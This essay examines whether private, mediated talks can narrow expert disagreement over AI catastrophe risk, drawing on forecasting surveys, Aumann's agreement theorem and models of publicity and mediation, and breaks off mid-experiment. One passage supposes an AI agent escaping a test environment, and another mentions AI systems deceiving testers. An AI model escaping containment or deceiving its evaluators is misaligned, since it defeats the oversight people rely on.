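# Can Confidential Mediated Dialogue Narrow Expert Disagreement About Catastrophic AI Risk?

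## The dispute over AI catastrophe and the dialogue proposed for it

Researchers, forecasters and commentators disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe for humanity. Some put the chance this century near one in a thousand, others near one in two. One proposed remedy is to bring a few people from each end together in private, with a neutral mediator and a promise that nobody will quote them afterwards. The rationale is that people reason more freely without an audience, and that a skilled mediator can steer them towards the questions that really divide them. The dialogue may narrow the disagreement, or it may only produce a joint statement of what the participants already agreed on.

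### How far apart the experts are

The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. The panel's 339 experts are highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also puts its questions to members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts.

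For the panel's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered for different imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is still merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median expert forecasts:

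| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert's estimate of the risk over the century is therefore five times as high if AI progresses rapidly. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median forecast for a catastrophe of that size from any cause is 15%, which makes AI the largest single concern by a wide margin.

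These medians don't show how widely the experts disagree, and the institute's summary gives no range of individual answers on this question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Kauk (2026) reanalysed those answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

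Those answers are three years old, a long time in this field, but the top of the range has hardly come down. In October 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, which he explicitly describes as a personal belief (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). When the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people from both ends of the range for an eight-week exchange in 2023, the two groups started at 20% and 0.12%, a difference of more than 150 times (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

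Some of the apparent disagreement is only about words. Insiders often state their estimate as "p(doom)", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. Such differences in definition can change the numbers enormously. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The forecasting panel's median for 2030 is at most 1%. These results are compatible because the MIT study counted anything above a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage as catastrophic, while the panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people. Two forecasts can only disagree if they share a threshold, a date and an assumption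 about what happens in between. The most important threshold in this dispute is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

### Skeptics, the concerned and everybody else

AI risk skeptics are people who put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century very low, typically under 1%. Most would object, fairly, to being described as relaxed about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose view of AI as "normal technology" is a common reference point for skeptics, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they don't mean to trivialise the task of adapting to it. They recommend resilience as the way to deal with potentially catastrophic risks. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through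 observation and experiment. In his view, the idea of an all-knowing superintelligence therefore rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence.

Superforecasters show that someone can expect serious harm from AI and still doubt that it will end the world. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median expert gave 12%, as Hadshar reported with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the 2026 wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert.

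The concerned are people who put the chance of catastrophe high enough for it to dominate policy, typically above 10%. They too would fairly object to being called prophets of doom, since most of them think the outcome depends on what people do. Some also think the danger is close. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

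Grouping experts by the probability they assign to catastrophe puts people with very different views on the same side. *AI Triad*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a public event at Harvard, divides the field into accelerationists, who see AI as a force for progress; safetyists, who fear existential risk; and skeptics, who reject stories of both salvation and doom and worry about AI deepening existing inequalities. An accelerationist and a skeptic may both put the chance of extinction under 1% and agree on almost nothing else. A mediator who treats them as one side might therefore be dealing with three parties instead of two.

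Many people belong to neither side. The median estimate among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%, which falls between the two. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is perhaps also in between. He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says that until recently climate change was his "anxiety of choice". A dialogue between the two sides leaves out this large group, and bringing a few invited people closer together might not reduce disagreement in the field.

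The most extreme positions get most of the attention, and they may be hardening. After a March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) warned of a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's present social effects and people worried about powerful future systems. If an expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe has become a sign of group membership, revising it in public is socially risky, which is the main reason to try revising it in private.

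### What the proposal adds to a debate

The two sides already talk. Members of the AI Futures Project, a group on the concerned side, have debated Narayanan and Kapoor in public several times. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also argues against six of the pair's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it well enough without first giving it the right goals. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander and several others argued by email about how far language models would improve. Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and his own side by its abilities.

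Four years later, Pinker and Alexander still disagreed. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in autumn 2026, and Pinker declined, saying that such debates are confrontational and do not seek truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed, but replied that truth had never been the purpose and that he wanted to read Pinker's own words back to him on a stage. The reply was mostly a joke, but it fairly describes how an audience draws debaters away from seeking truth.

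Removing the audience may not be enough to narrow the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that gave specialists and superforecasters four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views. The proposed dialogue adds confidentiality and a mediator, each of which can take weaker or stronger forms.

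Confidentiality is a promise that limits what participants may repeat outside. It can cover attribution, so that people may pass on a remark but not the name of the person who made it. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), which surveyed people in US national security, contains only aggregated answers and a few unattributed quotes. Confidentiality can also cover attendance, so that nobody may say who was there. Under the Chatham House Rule, which combines both protections, participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else took part. The strictest promise covers content, so that nobody may repeat what anyone said.

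Each degree of confidentiality addresses a different fear. A skeptic whose colleagues would think less of them for meeting with "doomers" needs secrecy about attendance. Someone who wants to try out a concession and perhaps take it back the next day needs the content kept secret too, because in a group of eight people a distinctive remark is easy to trace even without a name attached. But when the content is secret, outsiders learn only what the group agrees to publish and cannot check it.

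A mediator is a neutral person who prepares, runs and follows up talks between opponents and has no power to decide anything. A mediator may interview each participant alone beforehand, learn what they would never say in front of the others, and order the topics accordingly. Weeks later, the mediator may call participants to ask whether they kept their promises. A facilitator only runs the meeting. A debate moderator serves the audience and tries to give it a fair and lively exchange. An event's name doesn't reliably show which of these roles someone filled. The Berkman Klein event of November 2025 was subtitled "A Dialogue Across Differences", but Jonathan Zittrain moderated it as a one-hour public panel with three speakers.

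### Six things that can change

Two hypothetical participants, Ines and Martin, spend three days in mediated talks. Ines, a skeptic, puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and Martin puts it at 30%. If they both call the talks a success afterward, they could mean any of six things.

One possible outcome is belief convergence, a fall in the distance between what the two sides privately believe. It is the most demanding outcome and the one people usually mean by narrowing a disagreement. It isn't the same as getting closer to the truth, since two people can agree on a wrong number, and a group can agree closely because its members all rely on the same source. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and found that their answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the human researchers. Kauk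 doubts that these answers are independent judgments and thinks they probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts.

Or they may have learned that they had always disagreed less than they thought. If Ines had assumed Martin put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, hearing him say 30% would reduce the disagreement she perceived without changing either forecast. Researchers could measure this by asking each of them to guess the other's forecast before and after the dialogue.

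Ines and Martin may understand each other's arguments better. A good check is to have Ines write out Martin's case and ask him whether he would endorse it. Understanding doesn't have to bring people closer to agreement, because Ines might discover that Martin's worry rests on a premise she finds even less plausible than the one she had assumed he held.

Participants in the dialogue may simply like and trust each other more afterwards. That has some value in a field where one public intellectual can announce, even as a joke, that he will impugn another's honour. The added trust shows in how participants later write about each other and whether they answer each other's emails.

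Martin and Ines may agree on what to do even though their estimates of the risk differ widely. Gowers observes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. By the same arithmetic, a measure that halved the risk would save over a billion lives in expectation on Martin's estimate of the risk, and about four million on Ines's. Both could support the measure if it were cheap, so agreement on cheap measures is weak evidence that their beliefs have changed. They would probably disagree about a measure that halted a large industry for years.

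Finally, the participants may have produced a joint text, which warrants suspicion because it may be a bland consensus, one that every signatory could have signed before the talks began. To test for this, the mediator privately asks all participants at the outset which of a long list of statements, from harmless to controversial, they would sign. Afterwards the mediator compares each sentence of the joint text with those answers. The talks were not needed to reach agreement on any sentence that everyone had already accepted. If nobody kept such a record, a rougher test is to show the text to similar people from both camps who did not take part. If nearly all of them would sign it, the text is probably bland.

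How much a joint statement achieves depends on who signs it. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, 93% of surveyed audience members agreed with the statement before the talk began. It would have been a bland result for a dialogue among those people, but an achievement among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, when only about 40% of them agreed with it.

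A bland statement can still be useful, though. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so people who would use that ability immediately and people who only want to have it could both sign. Most of them could probably have signed a month earlier. But one signatory, John Schulman, gave as a reason that the statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination, and a statement can do that without changing any signatory's mind. The test of whether people could have signed a month earlier therefore measures what the talks contributed, but doesn't settle how useful the text is.

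### Measuring a narrower gap

Belief convergence is the easiest of the six outcomes to claim and the hardest to show. The Harvard talk is a good example of what a simple poll can show. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous audience polls from before and after the event, with responses matched for 89 people. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. None of the ten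 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

Kestin and Soares were right to ask the same question twice and to ask it anonymously. Participants in a mediated dialogue have even more reason to adjust what they say aloud. After three friendly days, Ines may find it almost rude to repeat "0.1%" to Martin's face, and back home she may feel she has to repeat it. Her private answer, given to someone who will never reveal it, therefore matters more than her public one. How much people adjust their public numbers is unclear. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* pointed out that three earlier anonymised surveys had given notably lower figures than the newest one, which doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that people hide their fears in public. Different people answered each survey, so the comparison proves little either way. Kestin and Soares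 concede that, even when answering anonymously, people who have just heard an hour of argument for high risk may feel pressure to report a high estimate.

The Harvard poll had no comparison group of similar people who answered the same questions at the same times but did not attend. For a dialogue that lasts weeks or months, this is the most important omission, because developments in AI keep changing people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the panel's first and eighth waves, less than a year apart. The share of experts who thought AI most likely to become a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% without any mediation. In 2025 a quarter of the panel gave AI less than a 30% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. By October 2026,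 as Alexander reminded Pinker, an OpenAI model had solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts in the eight-week exchange of 2023 credited outside events.

The gap between the two camps' forecasts will also tend to shrink without any dialogue, because organisers invite people whose forecasts are extreme. Anyone's forecast varies a little from week to week, and people picked at an extreme moment will on average give a less extreme answer the second time. The remedy is to recruit twice as many willing people as the talks need, choose the participants by lot, and ask the rest the same questions. This is inconvenient with perhaps a few dozen eligible experts in each camp, and the result will be noisy, but without a comparison group nobody can separate the effect of the mediator from the effect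 of the news.

Even with perfect data, how much a gap has narrowed depends on the scale. Percentage points are the obvious one. The other is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. On that scale 0.1% and 1% lie far apart, though less than one percentage point separates them. Here are Ines and Martin before their talks, followed by two ways in which the talks might have gone:

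| | Ines | Martin | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1% | 30% | 29.9 | 6.06 |
| Only Martin moves | 0.1% | 15% | 14.9 | 5.17 |
| Only Ines moves | 1% | 30% | 29.0 | 3.75 |

If Martin halves his forecast, the gap between his and Ines's also halves in percentage points but falls by only 15% in log-odds. If Ines raises hers tenfold, the gap barely changes in percentage points but falls by 38% in log-odds.

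Log-odds are useful because they track evidence. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor, which is how much more likely that evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so equal steps in log-odds correspond to equally strong evidence wherever one starts. Martin's move from 30% to 15% requires evidence that favours safety by a factor of about 2.4, while Ines's move from 0.1% to 1% requires evidence that favours danger by a factor of about 10. She has therefore changed her mind far more than he has, which a study measuring only percentage points would not show.

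Percentage points matter for decisions because expected harm is proportional to probability, and Martin's shift is much larger on that scale. Log-odds are also undefined at 0%, an answer some researchers gave in the 2023 survey. And 0.1% and 0.01% are far apart in log-odds, though a person who writes one may not mean anything very different from the other. It makes sense to report each side's movement on both scales and to let people type in their own numbers. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest of them "under 5%", so they would have recorded no change if Ines had been in their audience and moved from 0.1% to 4%, a fortyfold rise.

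## What theory predicts when people who disagree talk in private

According to a theorem in economics, if Ines and Martin meet its premises, they shouldn't finish a long, honest conversation with estimates as far apart as 0.1% and 30%. Real experts do finish such conversations far apart, so at least one premise must fail for them. Confidentiality and a mediator can fix some of these failures but not others.

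### Why honest talk should end in agreement

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same priors (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence) must give an event the same probability once their estimates are common knowledge. An estimate is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann notes that two people's estimates become common knowledge if they share them and trust each other.

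The proof starts with the set of all situations that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. Ines's estimate must be the same whatever she has privately learned within that set, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging her estimate over everything she might have learned therefore gives the same number, and this average is the probability of the event given their common knowledge. The same is true of Martin's estimate. Because they share a prior, there is only one such probability, so their estimates are equal.

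Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, which can be pictured as four cups in a row with a ball under one of them. Ines and Martin each estimate the probability that the ball is under an end cup, 1 or 4. Ines knows only whether the ball is in the left pair or the right pair, and Martin has looked only under cup 4. The ball is under cup 1. Ines says 50%, because cups 1 and 2 are both still possible for her. Martin says 33%, because he has ruled out only cup 4. They disagree even though each can work out the other's estimate without asking, because Martin can't tell whether Ines knows his.

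If they announce their estimates in turn, the disagreement disappears:

| Turn | Announcement | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines: 50% | Nothing, because she would say 50% for either pair |
| 2 | Martin: 33% | Cup 4 is empty, or he would have said 100% |
| 3 | Ines: 50% | The ball is in the left pair, or she would now have said 0% |
| 4 | Martin: 50% | They agree |

This is a small case of a process that John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis analysed in 1982. They proved that if the participants share a common prior and there are finitely many possible states, such an exchange always ends in agreement. Nobody in the example compromises. Ines never changes her number, and she conveys the most information when she repeats it.

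Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) show in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite sequence of estimates could be the start of a rational exchange, as long as nobody claims certainty. Two people could both say 25% for four turns and then both jump to 75%. They could also repeat two different numbers for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. So a researcher who has only the transcript can't prove that either side was being stubborn, and an early agreement may not last. But the result gives little reason to think that a real person who seems stubborn is being rational, because Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove it by inventing whatever private information the transcript requires.

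The exception is someone who gives a probability of 0% or 100%. They are in effect claiming to have a proof, and a rational listener who trusts them must accept it at once. The researchers who answered 0% in the 2023 survey presumably didn't mean to claim a proof.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", but a summary can leave out a lot. In another of Aumann's examples, two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each tosses it in private. Someone who sees one head should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and so should someone who sees three heads and a tail. A listener who hears only "two thirds" can't tell which tosses the speaker saw, and so can't tell how far to adjust their own estimate. Ideal reasoners would eventually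 resolve this through more rounds of announcements, but showing each other the tosses is much quicker.

People can agree completely and still miss the answer. Suppose that Ines and Martin each toss a fair coin in secret and estimate the chance that the two coins match. Both say 50%, and repeating their estimates would teach them nothing. If they told each other their results, they would know whether the coins match. A dialogue in which people share only forecasts may therefore do much worse than one in which they share reasons.

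### The premise that fails for AI risk

Ines and Martin can tell each other their forecasts, and after some days in one room they may trust that those forecasts are sincere. But talking can't give them a common prior if they didn't start with one. In the coin example, both start with the same view of the coin, but there is no agreed starting point for the arrival of machines more capable than people. Before looking at any benchmarks, Ines might group AI with electricity and the internet, which would put her starting estimate of the risk near zero, while Martin might group it with the arrival of a more capable species, which would put his much higher.

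In log-odds, a forecast is the prior plus the evidence. Ines's 0.1% could come from a prior of 0.1% and no evidence, or from a prior of 10% and evidence that favours safety by a factor of about 110. Martin could learn only her prior in the first case, but a great deal from her evidence in the second. He can't tell which is true from her forecast alone, so the mediator should ask both of them what they would have forecast before the evidence and how far each piece moved them.

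If the two sides in the 2022 forecasting tournament had disagreed mainly because they knew different things, four months of discussion should have brought them closer. It didn't, which is some evidence that differences in information aren't the main problem.

Aumann himself had doubts about the premise of common priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann remarked that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do in fact "disagree heartily". He didn't consider this conclusive, because such people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Different priors and mutual suspicion could both explain disagreement about AI risk. Skeptics may think that concerned experts have spent too long among people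 who share their fears, and concerned experts may think that skeptics dismiss whatever sounds like science fiction. Dialogue is more likely to reduce mutual suspicion than differences in priors, because each person can watch how the other handles an unwelcome argument.

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Harvey Lederman identifies four assumptions in the proof beyond the theorem's two stated premises. One is that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share, and another is that they have common knowledge that each updates it by the rules of probability. Hardly any pair of real experts meets these conditions. People also depart from the theorem's prediction outside AI. *Public Disagreement* (2012) starts from the fact that social groups often hold widely divergent beliefs even when everyone knows that they do.

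New evidence won't necessarily close the gap either. In *Political Polarization* (2006), Avinash Dixit and Jörgen Weibull explain how the failure of a government policy can lead some citizens to call for its reversal and others for a stronger dose, even if all of them are rational Bayesians. The same could happen with AI. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and engineers catch it within hours. Martin takes this as evidence that AI agents will try to escape, while Ines takes it as evidence that people will notice in time. Both have learned something from the incident, but they may end up further apart than before.

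### Meeting in the middle

Philosophers have asked what people should do when they can't trace a disagreement to different information. The standard case involves two epistemic peers, who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) has the best-known example, in which friends split a restaurant bill and each works out the shares in their head. One is confident everybody owes $43, and another is just as confident it is $45. Neither has been more reliable in the past. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, and most people who hear the story agree. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) argues more generally that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own.

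Thomas Kelly objected to this conciliatory view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) and later work. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 20%. One person sees this, but the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. If both must move to 50%, the person who reasoned well has to move as far as the one who didn't, and the evidence itself hardly counts. Kelly would let the person who judged correctly move much less. In practice, though, both people think they judged correctly. A good reply is that they therefore need a rule they can follow without knowing who is right, but this doesn't show that meeting halfway is the correct rule.

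Elga's view requires less of AI experts than it seems to. He discusses two people who disagree about abortion and nearly every related moral and factual question. Neither has reason to count the other as a peer, since each thinks the other is wrong about all the related questions too. Ines and Martin are in much the same position. They disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether a trained system will have goals of its own, and how well institutions will cope. Anyone who already thinks Martin is wrong about all of these can accept Elga's principle without changing their own view.

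Robert Fogelin went further in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), claiming that arguing works only when people share background beliefs and ways of settling questions. Without these, the disagreement is deep, and people who go on arguing are only persuading or pressuring each other. Part of the AI dispute looks like this. Many skeptics want a track record before they take a forecast seriously. Many of the concerned answer that extinction could never have one, so demanding it rules out the danger in advance. But not all of the dispute is deep. Ines and Martin accept the same arithmetic and mostly the same experimental methods, and they could agree today on how to measure whether a given AI system deceives its testers. A mediator can look for questions of that kind, but can't supply the missing standard of evidence for the rest.

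People who want to split the difference between their forecasts still have to choose how to average them. If the forecasts are 25% and 0.1%, averaging the probabilities gives about 12.6%. Averaging the log-odds (−1.1 and −6.9) gives −4.0, which is a probability of about 1.8%. The first compromise is seven times the second. A forecast of 12.6% would place the pair among the concerned, while 1.8% is below the median AI researcher's forecast in 2023.

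The two methods also differ in how far each person must move. To reach 12.6%, the skeptic must multiply their odds of catastrophe by about 143, while the worried expert divides theirs by only 2.3. To reach 1.8%, each changes their odds by the same factor of about 18. Skeptics could understandably feel that averaging probabilities means giving in to the other side.

The right average depends on the kind of disagreement. Someone who thinks one of the two experts has the correct model of the world, and would bet evenly on which, should average their probabilities, because that is how probabilities of alternatives combine. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if each expert has weighed the evidence imperfectly and the errors run in both directions. It also gives the same result whether the experts average before or after updating on new evidence. If both accept a finding that multiplies the odds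 of catastrophe by ten, averaging log-odds gives 15.4% in either order, while averaging probabilities gives 59% if they average first and 39% if they update first. There is no theorem for deciding which description fits Ines and Martin, so a mediator who proposes "meeting halfway" has already taken a side on a substantive question.

### What an audience does to an honest expert

So far Ines and Martin have said what they believe, but economists and political scientists have also modelled people who may not. In David Stasavage's model of public debate (*Polarization and Publicity*, 2007), representatives have private information about which policy would work, and their supporters can't be sure whether a given representative shares their interests. In public, even a loyal representative may repeat what supporters already think in order to look loyal, despite having information that contradicts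 it. Listeners know this and learn little, so the two camps' beliefs stay apart. In private, the representative gains nothing by posturing and is more likely to share the information, but supporters can no longer observe whose interests their representative is defending.

For AI experts, the supporters are colleagues, readers and funders. Suppose Ines has written for years that the danger is negligible, but has quietly raised her estimate from 0.1% to 5%. Say that telling others is worth 3 units to her, because she wants the field to get this right, and that she would lose 10 units in standing, invitations and friendships if her new estimate became public. In front of an audience she would end up 7 units worse off, so she repeats the old number. In a closed room where she sees a 10% chance of a leak, her expected loss is only 1 unit, so she gains 2 by speaking. She would keep quiet if she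 thought a leak was more than 30% likely. The effect of privacy therefore depends on how likely participants think a leak is.

Of 100 skeptics, 20 have moved to 5%, as Ines has, but only five of them are secure enough to say so in public. Martin hears the other 95 say 0.1%, though 15 of them no longer believe it. Before any of them spoke, he would have given each a 20% chance of having changed their mind. After hearing "0.1%" from a skeptic, he should still put that chance at about 16%, so he has learned almost nothing. The skeptics' public forecasts average about 0.35%, while their private ones average 1.08%. If all 20 spoke up in private, Martin would discover that the skeptics' average forecast is about three times what they say in public. If none of the hundred had changed their mind, he would hear the same forecasts in private as in public.

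The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, describes self-censorship as an equilibrium and shows why telling the truth can be a bad choice even for sincere people. If only defectors voice doubts, colleagues will take anyone who voices a doubt for a defector, so loyal doubters have good reason to stay silent. Their silence keeps that inference accurate, which gives them reason to remain silent. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, apply similar reasoning to committee members concerned about their careers, who may hesitate to dissent if the record will be published.

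In bargaining models, an audience can change how hard negotiators push. In Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, negotiators act for clients who can't directly observe their skill. Less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look better than they are when clients watch the whole negotiation, but this incentive weakens when clients see only the final deal. In a confidential dialogue that ends in a joint statement, outsiders likewise see only the result. The analogy is loose because experts aren't hired to bargain over a probability, though the behaviour is also familiar from panel discussions on AI.

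Some arguments favour keeping an audience. Experts risk their reputations when they change their minds in public, which makes the change more believable than a concession over dinner that they may withdraw the next morning. Errors are also more likely to go unchallenged in private, because no outside specialist is there to object. Stasavage's earlier *Open-door or closed-door?* similarly treats transparency as a trade-off, since it increases accountability but also encourages posturing. John Pitseys goes further in *Por que o ideal deliberativo justifica a publicidade*. He grants that publicity can encourage conformity and empty rhetoric, but argues from the Belgian state reform of 2010–2011 that nobody can show that closed-door talks do less harm.

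The theory also doesn't imply that every audience silences people. *Online Deliberation Design* (2013) reports that participants in deliberative polls, which survey ordinary citizens before and after they discuss policy, changed their opinions about as much when national television broadcast the event as when nobody recorded it. This result is compatible with the posturing models because those citizens had no supporters to disappoint and no published record to defend. The same review cites psychological research in which people considered counterarguments more seriously when they faced an audience whose opinions they didn't know. An audience is harmful when a speaker knows what it wants to hear and depends on its approval, which is far more often true of a prominent AI skeptic or worrier than of a randomly chosen citizen.

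People in a closed meeting still speak in front of each other. Ines may be less afraid of Martin than of the two fellow skeptics beside her, whom she will keep seeing at conferences. In that case, she would disclose the 5% only if she spoke with the mediator alone.

### What a mediator can add

A neutral mediator can help two parties exchange information, even though the mediator typically knows less about the subject than either of them. Maria Goltsman, Johannes Hörner, Gregory Pavlov and Francesco Squintani showed why in *Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation* (2009). In their model, one party knows a fact and the other must make a decision that depends on it. The informed party wants a somewhat different decision from the one the facts justify, and so has a reason to distort the truth. The two can talk directly for as long as they like, or the informed party can report to a mediator,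 who then makes a non-binding recommendation.

The best mediator in this model filters messages and adds some noise, so that the decision-maker learns something but can't reconstruct exactly what the informed party said. Because this limits the damage a report can do, the informed party is willing to report more truthfully.

In a simpler version, Ines privately doubts one standard skeptical argument, say that people could always switch a dangerous system off. She would like to discuss it and doesn't mind if Martin suspects her doubt, but she doesn't want him to be sure of it. If asked directly, she defends the argument. The mediator announces a rule. If Ines admits a doubt in the private interview, the topic goes on the agenda. If she admits none, it still has a one-in-four chance of being added at random. Suppose Martin initially thought there was a 20% chance that she had doubts. If he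 sees the topic on the agenda, he should raise this to 50%, and if he doesn't, he should lower it to zero. He learns a good deal either way. If the topic is on the agenda, the argument gets examined, and Ines can still say that discussing it was the mediator's idea.

Goltsman and colleagues also found that a mediator helps only when the two parties' interests differ moderately. In their model, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the informed party wants a decision that is higher than the decision-maker's ideal by a fixed amount. If that amount is at most an eighth, the two can do just as well by talking directly. If it is a half or more, even the best mediator can't get any information from the informed party. Between these limits, the mediator helps. When the amount is a quarter, for example, one direct message conveys nothing, while the best mediated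 exchange cuts the decision-maker's expected squared error by 25%.

The model's mechanism carries over to real mediation, although real mediators don't choose the agenda at random and no one has measured the conflict between AI experts on a scale from 0 to 1. A mediator who interviews people alone and then decides what to raise, without saying who prompted it, does something similar by using their own judgment. This requires both sides to trust the mediator's rule and at least one of them to have something to hide. In the model, the two parties share a common prior, so it offers no help to Ines and Martin if they have told each other everything and still start from different priors. A mediator could then help them see that their disagreement comes from those priors, which would improve their understanding without moving either forecast.

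### When privacy should matter

The models all make the testable prediction that privacy helps only where public positions differ from private beliefs or where somebody is withholding information. The two cases should look different in the data. If Ines has been hiding a forecast of 5%, an anonymous survey would already show it, and a private conversation would change Martin's estimate of her forecast much more than it changed her own belief. If instead an employee of an AI company reveals worrying test results that the company hasn't published, the listeners' forecasts should change, and those who knew least beforehand should change theirs most. Where experts have already said publicly what they think and why, talking in private shouldn't change their forecasts.

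## Experiments on secrecy, anonymity and facilitated discussion

Laboratory researchers can decide what each person knows, who is watching and what the right answer is, so they can test predictions about privacy that nobody could check in a real dispute over AI. But most participants in these experiments were students with no public record to defend, and none of the questions concerned an AI catastrophe.

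### What people admit when someone is watching

In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016), 132 students in Zurich played a guessing game in committees of two. In each round, a coin toss selected either a blue jar, with 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, or a red jar, with the numbers reversed, and the committee had to decide which it was. Each member had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball that was certain to match the jar's colour. Otherwise, the member received a random ball from the jar, which matched 55% of the time. The two members told each other a colour, chatted online for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red only if both voted for it, so blue was the default.

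A third student, the observer, then estimated how likely the members were to have been well informed. The higher the estimate, the more a member earned, and members earned nothing directly for getting the jar right. This is a caricature of an expert with a reputation to protect, but it isolates the incentive that matters here. Fehrler and Hughes varied how much the observer could see, and committees chose the wrong jar this often:

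| What the observer saw | Jar was blue | Jar was red | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Everything, including the chat | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

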